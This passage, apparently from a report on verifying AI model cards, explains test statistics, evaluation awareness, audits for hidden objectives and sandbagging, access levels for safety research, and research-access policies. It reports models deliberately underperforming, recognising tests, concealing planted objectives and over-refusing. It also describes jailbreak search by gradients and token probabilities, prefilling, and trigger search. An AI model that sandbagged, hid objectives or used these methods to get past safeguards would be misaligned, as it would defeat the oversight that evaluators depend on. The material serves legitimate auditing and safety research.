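The last column gives upper limits, and the true number could be zero. A developer can accept 10,000 failures a day if they are rude answers, but not if they are working recipes for nerve gas.

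The upper limit is higher if the trials are not independent. A developer may reach 300 trials by running 30 prompts ten times each. If the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the test amounts to 30 trials and the upper limit is about 9.5%. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the limit for 300 trials doubles to about 2%. To make these corrections, readers need the number of different prompts and the grader's error rate as well as the number of trials.

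Mixing versions of a model causes a similar problem. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of a check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests and had a model grade them. If the grader found no sandbagging, the upper limit on the sandbagging rate would be 0.3%. But the transcripts came from several versions of Opus 4.6, two of them only partly trained. If 250 came from the final version, the limit for that version would be about 1.2%.

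The same arithmetic applies when the developer wants to show that a model cannot do something. No successes in 300 attempts is compatible with a success rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts and can tell when one has worked has a 63% chance of at least one success. METR raised a related point about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had described as unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes. METR thought it plausible that the model could reliably do hour-long software tasks if someone ran it a thousand times and took a vote among the answers. It did not think this made the model a sabotage risk, because the method would be costly and impractical, and sabotage would require much harder tasks.

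### Models that recognise tests

These calculations assume that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. A model that can recognise a test may behave better there than elsewhere, in which case more trials of the same kind do not help. Suppose the model recognises 240 of the 300 trials and always behaves well in those. Only the other 60 are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the upper limit rises from 1% to about 4.9%. If it recognises all 300, the test sets no limit. The developer cannot reliably count the recognised trials, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

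In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model may do worse on purpose. *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo Research's page listing its work on covert misbehaviour by models, reports that in September 2025 Apollo found that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed and was strongly aware of being tested. It also reports that in May 2026 Apollo found the highest rate of test awareness it had yet observed, in Meta's Muse Spark. Such awareness removes the main reason to assume that a model behaves the same way in real use, though it does not prove that the model behaves differently.

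Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken time. Its decision is not evidence for or against the model, but a reader who knows only that Apollo had access and reported nothing alarming could easily mistake it for a clean result.

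Apollo has continued to assess other models, often by comparing them with earlier ones. In July 2026 it reported finding no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than its baseline models. Such a comparison is most useful when the models recognise tests about equally often. If the newer model recognises tests more often, it may look better than its predecessor without being any safer.

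METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which made METR suspect that there was more. METR was more confident in its conclusion about the risk because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from real use avoids the problem of test recognition, but it covers only misbehaviour that somebody notices.

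In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and lists this as a limitation of its case. Someone checking a model card should look at how often the model remarked that it was in a test, whether its behaviour changed when it did, and whether the developer compared the results with records of real use.

### Reporting standards

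Published standards for reporting tests cover much of what the Opus 5.5 summary lacks. STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, fits best because its first version deals with chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and supplied a three-page template. Developers use the template to explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how hard testers tried to elicit the model's best performance, how people scored on the test, and how the results affected the conclusion. For Opus 5.5, a completed template would cover most of the third and fourth steps for the automated tests. It would help less with the experts' assessments, which mattered most for Mythos 5.1.

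*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the evaluators. It recommends reporting their identity and background, the scope of their work, their methods, their access and resources, process integrity safeguards, and review arrangements. An audit card for Opus 5.5 would state what Frontier Design and METR each tested, for how long and with which version of the model, and whether either had looked at weapons. That would complete the fifth step but would not improve the test itself.

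The newest proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), is meant to avoid giving developers another form to fill in. Its software combines existing records of models, benchmarks and test runs, and links a score to exactly what was measured. For instance, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to the accuracy on the advanced part of a question set called MATH-500. The software also flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, shows whether the developer or a third party reported the result, and marks scores that may not be comparable.

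Reuel and colleagues applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and a third party had both reported a result, third parties had given 16.6% of these settings and developers none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Because this last figure covers only the small minority of results with more than one source, it is a poor estimate of how many other scores are wrong, but it is still a good reason to look for a second source before citing a score.

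An empty field in an evaluation card means that the software found nothing in the records it uses. The developer may have published the setting elsewhere. For Opus 5.5, the software would be useful for public benchmarks such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, where it could show Anthropic's score beside anyone else's. It could add little on confidential expert assessments, because it relies on published material.

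### What a reader of the unredacted text can add

METR's reviews show which parts of a safety argument become easier to check with confidential material. For its October 2025 review of the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team. It also saw sample data from alignment tests and the internal evidence behind an earlier ruling on the model's autonomy. Anthropic answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR asked, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, how much more computing power had gone into the newer model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

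METR also had Anthropic complete a checklist to confirm assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers, so the public has to trust METR that the answers were satisfactory.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, and METR judged them by four criteria: how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any removed passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ, and the progress of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be fairly sure that nothing was missing elsewhere.

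METR found the redactions reasonable overall, but some of them removed information that mattered to the argument. Anthropic's conclusion covered both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, so readers needed to know how similar the two models were. METR agreed that the conclusion extended to Opus 4.1, based on information the public could not see. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some detail on the difference to the public version and stated that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power. Public readers can follow this step of the reasoning, but have to take METR's word for part of the evidence.

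Most of METR's disagreements did not depend on confidential information. METR objected that a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks was barely evidence that it was unreliable at complex tasks. Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on misaligned goals without mentioning them in its chain of thought, and that simple reasoning about such goals might go unnoticed. A careful reader of the public report could have raised either point, but METR could raise them before publication, and Anthropic responded. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the issues.

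The May 2026 review of the section on automated research is the most critical. It focuses on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that people are poor at estimating such things. In summarising the results, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can noticeably change the results of such a small survey. METR added that AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it could fully automate it, a possibility missing from the overall argument.

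METR's 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6 and of automated research each exist in two versions because Anthropic revised its text after METR had read it. In both cases, METR recommends the review of the original text. That text shows how well Anthropic argued before an outsider pointed out the mistakes, so it is the better guide to reports that no outsider has reviewed.

A reader should also compare the card's date with the dates of any outside reviews. In the Opus 5.5 card of 22 September 2026, Anthropic cites its August risk report for the judgement that misalignment risk is low. METR published its review of the report's misalignment part on 20 October and its review of the part on automated research on 5 November, so neither was available when the card was released. Neither review covers chemical or biological weapons, so they don't help a reader check the CB-2 verdict.

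## Which safety questions can be studied through an API

A researcher with an ordinary API account can test some of the claims in a model card. If a developer claims that its model refuses 99% of requests for malware, she can send a few hundred such requests and count the refusals. The same method is a weak test of a claim that the model has no hidden objectives, because a hidden objective may affect the answers only in situations she hasn't thought to try.

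### Matching the question to the access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access into five categories. Sampling means sending prompts automatically and collecting the answers, sometimes with token probabilities or control over how the software picks each token. The other four are fine-tuning the model, inspecting its internals, modifying them (for instance, switching off one part to see what changes), and having background information and materials, such as the training data or related models of different sizes. The taxonomy has no category for a hidden chain of thought, which mattered much less in 2023.

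Bucknall and Trager looked at how 66 safety papers, published between 2020 and April 2023, had used these forms of access. Only six papers studied models solely through an API, and five of those were about evaluation. None of the 19 papers on alignment or the 25 on interpretability relied solely on an API. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 used models built by the researchers' own organisation, while academics mostly used models with public weights. The search began with papers from five AI organisations, so the sample probably overstates industry's share of the research.

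They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all academics, described access as a major factor in which projects they could pursue. People who worked on evaluation felt less constrained, because they mostly study what a model does and don't need to explain why.

The table below applies this to six common safety questions. "Needed" marks the least access that lets a researcher give a reasonable answer, and "helps" marks access that makes the answer easier to get or more reliable.

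| Question | Sampling | Token probabilities | Raw chain of thought | Fine-tuning | Helpful-only model | Activations | Weights or gradients | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model refuse? | Needed | Helps | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| What is the worst it will do? | Needed | Helps | Helps | Helps | – | Helps | Needed | Helps |
| Does it have a hidden objective? | Needed | – | Helps | – | – | Helps | Helps | Helps |
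| Does its chain of thought reflect how it reached the answer? | Needed | – | Needed | – | – | Helps | – | – |
| Did training remove a capability or only suppress it? | Needed | – | – | Needed | Helps | Helps | – | – |
| What did the developer's training change? | Needed | – | – | Helps | Helps | – | – | Needed |

Refusal rates are the easiest to study, but an API user measures the model together with any filters the developer has added. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let an auditor test the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a request, the auditor can't tell whether the model would have refused it. The measured rate is correct for that API but may be wrong for another product built on the same model.

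To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, a researcher can add a misleading hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. She can do most of this with only a summary of the chain of thought, but if the summary doesn't mention the hint, she doesn't know whether the model or the summariser left it out.

Researchers need fine-tuning to test whether a capability has been removed, because a model that fails at a task may never have learned it, or may have learned it and then learned to refuse or answer badly. Using a helpful-only model rules out refusal as the cause. Brief fine-tuning on the task can also reveal a capability that doesn't show in the model's answers for other reasons, but if the model still fails, the researcher may not have trained it well.

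Outsiders often cannot answer questions about the effects of training, even when the experiment is simple. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who tried to explain a model's odd behaviour on the assumption that its developer had trained it with human feedback. After publication, the researcher received credible evidence that the developer had not, so the explanation no longer held. In another case, researchers wanted to measure the effect of training a model to follow instructions by comparing two OpenAI models, but gave up because they could not find out whether both had started from the same base model. In both cases, API access was enough to observe the behaviour, but explaining it required facts that only OpenAI had.

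### What each further form of access adds

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a model must guess which inputs to try, and that each additional form of access helps her choose inputs better or learn about the model without them.

Token probabilities help researchers study rare behaviour. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and its first token determines whether it will comply. A researcher who only samples responses would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this happen once. With token probabilities, she can read the probability of 0.0001 from a single request, provided the API reports tokens that unlikely. She can also use the probabilities to search for a jailbreak. If a change of wording raises the chance of compliance from 0.0001 to 0.001, she knows she is getting closer, although she would probably still see only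 refusals in the text.

Gradients make this search much faster because they indicate which changes to try. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on models with public weights. Attackers found a prompt that worked on the public model and then sent it to the closed one. An API user can do the same, so she can make some use of white-box methods. But the attack may not transfer, and a failed transfer is weak evidence that the closed model is safe.

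With access to activations, an auditor can also alter the model's internal state directly instead of changing its input text. Activations are continuous, so they are easier than text to optimise with gradients. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures, including backdoors and deception, are easier to find this way, and that a model that withstands such attacks deserves more trust. The method may raise false alarms, though, because some internal states that cause bad behaviour may not correspond to any text a user could type.

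Auditors can also train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and estimates, for instance, whether the model is being deceptive. Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute, because models often explain their decisions in ways that don't match how they made them.

Fine-tuning can reveal harmful capabilities that safety training often leaves in place. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of examples brought such a capability back. This matters for any model whose weights are public or whose developer sells fine-tuning, since users could do the same.

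Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This access helps an auditor decide where to look. If she knows which tests the developer has already run, she can run others instead. She can also search the training data for harmful content or planted examples, and use it to trace a fault in the model back to its source.

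### Searching for a five-token trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible triggers is

50,000^5 ≈ 3 × 10^23.

A tester sending a billion requests a second would need about ten million years to try every possible sequence. If she sent a million random sequences, her chance of hitting the trigger would be about 3 in a billion billion, so finding nothing would be almost no evidence that the model has no such backdoor.

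With gradients, she doesn't have to try every sequence. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Let L be a score that falls as the bad behaviour becomes more likely. If she replaces a token whose embedding is e_old with one whose embedding is e_new, the change in the score is roughly

ΔL ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∂L/∂e.

One gradient calculation gives a researcher ∂L/∂e for all five positions, which she can use to estimate the effect of all 250,000 possible single-token replacements. She runs the model on the few hundred that look most promising, keeps the one that works best and repeats. Five hundred rounds with 500 candidates each require 250,000 runs.

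This works only if the tester knows what bad behaviour she is looking for, since otherwise she can't define L, and if the score improves at least slightly when part of the trigger is right. If four correct tokens out of five have no effect, the gradient may give her almost no direction. If each correct token does have a measurable effect, a tester with token probabilities could find the trigger without gradients by trying all 50,000 tokens in each of the five positions in turn, which also takes 250,000 requests. So the enormous number above shows that blind sampling can't find an arbitrary trigger, but not that white-box access always can. Searching the training data might be the quickest route, because if someone planted the backdoor with poisoned examples, the trigger will appear in them many times.

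### Tests with planted problems

Researchers can test how much access matters by planting a problem in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 game run by Anthropic researchers, the model had an objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its training scores answers, and had been trained to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that skilled people can find such an objective, but a game with one model and four teams provides little evidence about which form of access is best, because the teams also differ in skill and luck, and nobody can replay the game once they know the answer.

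The UK's AI Security Institute ran a more demanding game with FAR.AI and Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two of them deliberately underperformed in tests unless the input contained a kind of password. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them strange habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the underperformers.

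In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes on the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It judged that all three normal models were deliberately underperforming, and that the only model fit for release was "Cedar", one of the two that really were underperforming. Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter model that the red team had trained to imitate one with 8 billion parameters, so its mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. One of the normal models that the blue team misjudged was a copy of that weaker model, padded with layers that did nothing.

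The blue team also had the probes, so this was not a pure test of black-box access. But it based most of its verdicts on prompting and transcripts, which misled it. The probes had correctly indicated deception in Cedar across many tasks, but the blue team did not trust the results enough to act on them, partly because double negatives also triggered the probes. White-box access would have improved the verdicts if the team had known when to trust the probes.

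In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its full performance, and the blue team identified it as an underperformer. The team still got only two of the five models right. It had correctly suspected the other underperformer, Oak, in the first phase, but changed its mind. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and its password was a change in the indentation of the tool descriptions from four spaces to two. The blue team ran out of time before it could fine-tune any model on hacking tasks. A later test showed that doing so would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

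Even fine-tuning did not clearly distinguish underperforming models from honest ones. One honest model improved by 10 points on a science test after the same training. Oak gained 35 points from fine-tuning but only 13 from its password, so the fine-tuning result would have overstated its deliberate underperformance. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use fine-tuning to remove underperformance, which is easier than proving it was there. They also warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform on their own.

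Black-box methods did better in an easier trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort to hide anything. With only transcripts and prompts and 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of the two underperforming models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three honest models. Sampling may therefore be adequate for a model that misbehaves clumsily but fail badly against one trained to deceive testers.

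AuditBench gives the strongest evidence for black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. The behaviours ranged from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

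| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | Control of the input format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a second model writing the prompts | Control of the input format | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a second model writing them | Prefilling | 51.6% |
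| The same three tools without a second model | As above | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best black-box tools did better there too. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, and in 15 with prefilled answers written by a second model.

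Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. No white-box tool helped to find it. The user's employer is in effect a trigger, which the agent did not have to guess because the model had learned in training what such users write. This gets around the arithmetic in the last section, at least for triggers that a model can be induced to reproduce.

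An ordinary API account may still not be an adequate substitute for the weights. The three successful tools are black-box, meaning they use only inputs and outputs, but they need more control over the input than a chat interface gives. One is prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. The other two require the tester to drop or rearrange the hidden markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. If an API accepts only properly formatted conversations, its users can use only the methods in the first row of the table.

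The white-box tools may also have been at a disadvantage because the agent often failed to use what it was given. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a second model. In another case, the sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, which was directly relevant to a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might get more out of activations. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

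A newer experiment suggests why black-box audits succeed with some models and fail with others. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases planted in models that answer clinical questions. The success of black-box audits correlated closely (0.79) with how often a model's chain of thought openly used the bias when the model gave a biased answer. This doesn't prove that the auditor succeeded by reading the reasoning, since a model that states its bias openly may also show it more plainly in its answers. Still, the correlation is a reason to expect worse results from an API that hides the chain of thought.

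In all of these experiments, somebody had planted the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

### The case for black-box testing

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives reasons to want black-box access even when an auditor could have more. An answer the system has given is more conclusive evidence than its activations or training data, from which an auditor has to infer what the system would do. Black-box tests also work regardless of a model's design, so an auditor can run the same test on different companies' products and repeat it after each update. They cost less than studying a model's internals and do not reveal trade secrets. Auditors can also use them to try situations that haven't arisen yet, which is impossible with records of past use.

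The paper recommends treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Suppose the auditor presumes that a model fails to refuse at most 1% of harmful requests. In 300 independent trials, she would then expect at most about three failures. Nine failures would be strong evidence against the presumption, because a model with a 1% failure rate would produce nine or more less than 0.5% of the time. An API is enough for this test. If the law instead presumed the model unsafe until the developer proved otherwise, the developer might need evidence that no API test could supply. How much access an audit requires therefore depends partly on who bears the burden of proof.

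The paper also concedes that black-box tests can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Finding out whether a company was negligent requires documents.

### What commercial APIs allow

API features differ between providers and between models from the same provider, so a researcher should find out what the API allows for the exact model version before she designs a study. OpenAI, for example, let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, but that says nothing about its newer models. A few trial requests will answer most of the questions:

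- Token probabilities: request them and see how many alternatives the API returns at each position. Five are enough to compare likely answers, but a rare harmful one will usually not be among them.
- Raw chain of thought: check the documentation for whether the API returns the original text or a summary, because a fluent summary can easily pass for the original.
- Prefilled answers: send a conversation that ends partway through the model's reply. If the API supports prefilling, the model continues from there. Otherwise the API returns an error or the model starts a new reply.
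- Fine-tuning: check which models and training methods are available, and whether the provider screens the examples. A screen that rejects harmful examples will rule out most tests for suppressed dangerous capabilities.

The best-documented attempt to do alignment research through another company's API is an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in June and early July 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's side. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini through OpenAI's public API and compared them with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that they would not interfere with the tests, an accommodation that an ordinary customer could not have arranged.

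Anthropic's tests only required sampling from the models. Its main tool was a Claude-based agent that played the user and simulated the environment. The agent held around 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns with each model, and a Claude model graded the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks or making drugs, when their instructions encouraged it. A simple direct request was usually enough. The tests also measured excessive caution. In these deliberately extreme scenarios, o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

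But Anthropic could not use any of its tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. If o3 behaved well in a scenario, Anthropic could not check whether the model had considered behaving badly or had noticed that the scenario was a test. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it was incompatible with the version of the API that Anthropic's software supported best. An academic with the same API account would have run into the same limits, since Anthropic's researchers had enough skill and money, and OpenAI was cooperating with them.

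Bowman and colleagues caution that their scores depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting instructions, so only clear differences between models are informative. They also note that they tested the Claude models without extended thinking and knew their own models much better than OpenAI's. The results describe models accessed through an API, and ChatGPT may behave differently because it has its own instructions and filters.

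### Which reasons for withholding apply to which access

Developers' worries about trade secrets and misuse apply much more to some forms of access than to others. An API can expose trade secrets by letting a rival copy the model's behaviour or work out its design.

A rival can start copying a model with only the plain text that every customer receives, by training its own model on those outputs. Bucknall and Trager warned in 2023 that this method, called distillation, was already a cheap way to improve a weaker model. The concern is more serious for token probabilities, because they show how the model rated every alternative as well as which token it picked. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained Cedar on the small model's full probabilities and found that this improved the imitation and helped it carry over to other tasks. A raw chain of thought is probably valuable to a copyist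 too, since it shows how the model works through a problem. But distillation usually takes a great deal of text, so the risk of copying is a good argument against selling raw reasoning to everyone, and a weaker one against giving an approved researcher a few thousand examples.

Extraction means working out the model's design or weights from what the API returns. For example, token probabilities can reveal how many activations a typical language model uses in its last step. In that step, the model multiplies a list of d activations, h, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a list of scores, z = Wh, which the model converts into probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000, z has 50,000 entries, but it depends on only d numbers. If d is 8,000, at most 8,000 lists of scores can be linearly independent, so an outsider who collects enough lists can find d by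 counting the independent ones. Using the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the scores changes the count by at most one. Finding d is much harder if the API reports probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

Access to activations and gradients reveals more about a model's design, and access to the weights reveals all of it. However, the risk doesn't always increase in that order. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small part of the weights would probably be harmless, while sharing the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the weights. Kembery and colleagues also warn that access to one component of a model may let users learn about another.

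A developer could reduce this risk by running the researcher's analysis on its own computers and returning only the result. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activations it uses, or switch off part of a model without knowing the values she is removing. One of their interviewees thought researchers could map some of a model's internal structure without seeing these values, but another thought any useful version of this approach would reveal the number and size of the model's parts.

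Misuse is the main reason to withhold helpful-only models and weights and to restrict fine-tuning, since all three let a user get around the model's refusals. It is also a reason to restrict prefilling, because a model that appears to have begun answering a harmful request is more likely to finish. Kembery and colleagues add that a visible chain of thought might make future models easier to jailbreak. But misuse is a poor reason to withhold read-only access to activations, because reading them does not weaken the model's refusals.

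Bucknall and Trager would limit information about training data to the most trusted researchers because it could help dangerous capabilities spread, and they warn that sharing it may also face considerable legal barriers. But the researchers they interviewed often wanted much less, such as which model they were using and how the developer had trained it. Shortly before the interviews, OpenAI had published a list that matched the models in its papers to the names in its API. One interviewee called the list "hugely helpful".

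## Rules, costs and model changes that limit API research

An API can have every feature a study needs and still be unusable for it. The terms of service may forbid the tests, a filter may block them, or the developer may sell access to the model only to selected customers. The study may also cost too much, or the model may change before anyone can repeat the work.

### Permission to test

Researchers have to try to get past a safeguard to find out whether it works, and terms of service often forbid that. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) point out in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* that a developer can't easily tell researchers from attackers, because both send the same kinds of prompt.

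Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. In their summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report that the terms of every company except Cohere often prohibited research on jailbreaks and similar flaws. Companies could close a researcher's account, often with no formal appeal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. People who tested whether Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted images lost several paid accounts without a refund. Harrington and Vermeulen thought suspensions were fairly rare overall, but even a small risk may deter someone who needs the same account for other work.

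Lawsuits are a more remote danger. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and lets companies sue over it. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to use a database do not break this law by using it for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen argue from this ruling that a researcher who only sends prompts through her own account has arguably broken the terms of service but not the law, though they say the position on jailbreaks is still unclear. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that protect copyrighted works, and probably matters more for tests of image generators.

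Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two promises to researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close or restrict their accounts for this research. Researchers need both, because a company that has agreed not to sue can still end a study by suspending the account.

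One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would cover only people who had obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, which a court could check afterwards. This works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone extracting malware has to decide at once whether to suspend the account. For suspensions, they suggest having independent third parties help review researchers in advance, or at least help review disputed cases.

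In 2024, OpenAI came closest to offering a legal safe harbour. After seeing a draft of the proposal, it extended its existing protection for security research to "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still described none of the seven companies as offering comprehensive protection.

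Companies revise their terms often, so these findings can't be relied on to describe what any company offers in late 2026. A researcher should check whether the current terms include both promises and whether those promises cover safety research as well as traditional security flaws. If either promise is missing, she can ask the company for written permission that names her account and the tests she plans to run.

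A researcher should also check whether the terms restrict how she can use a model's outputs. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted in the forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), forbid using its services to build competing products, including to "develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, this could cover training a small classifier on Claude's answers, although the clause as a whole is about competition.

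### Safeguards that block safety research

An automated filter can block requests even from researchers who have permission to make them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it put classifiers in front of the model to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. The API refused flagged requests unless the customer had turned on the same fallback.

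Anthropic hid a fourth safeguard from users, though the 319-page system card disclosed it. Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. It could do this by changing the prompt, steering the activations or lightly fine-tuning the model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers protested within hours, and that Anthropic soon apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

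Silently weakening a model is worse for research than having it refuse, because it corrupts the data. If a model does badly on a test of AI research skills, an outsider can't tell whether it lacks the skill or its developer has held it back. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives a serious argument for silence. Many automated jailbreaks try one variant of a prompt after another and keep those that escape the filter, so a visible warning helps the attacker. However, users can't report false alarms they don't see, and the post questions why Anthropic did not also use silent safeguards against cyberattacks, where a jailbreak seems more dangerous.

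Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 still refuse some of this work. The refused topics Anthropic lists are distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design and some low-level chip programming. Anthropic also treats attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking as distillation and blocks them, which might affect researchers studying whether the model's reasoning is faithful.

Most of the evidence that filters obstruct safety research in particular comes from comments on another forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, from mid-2026. The post's author had not heard of refusals blocking outside safety researchers, but several commenters disagreed. One wrote that cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue" for their team's work on controlling AI systems, even with Opus 4.8. Another, whose strategy research at Forethought involved reviewing documents and thinking through arguments,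 was blocked "reasonably often" in about five days of using Fable. A commenter from METR thought that permanent Fable safeguards would seriously weaken METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research. These reports come from people who chose to comment, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### Programmes for vetted users

Developers' main answer is to relax the filters for people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since 6 October 2026:

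| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

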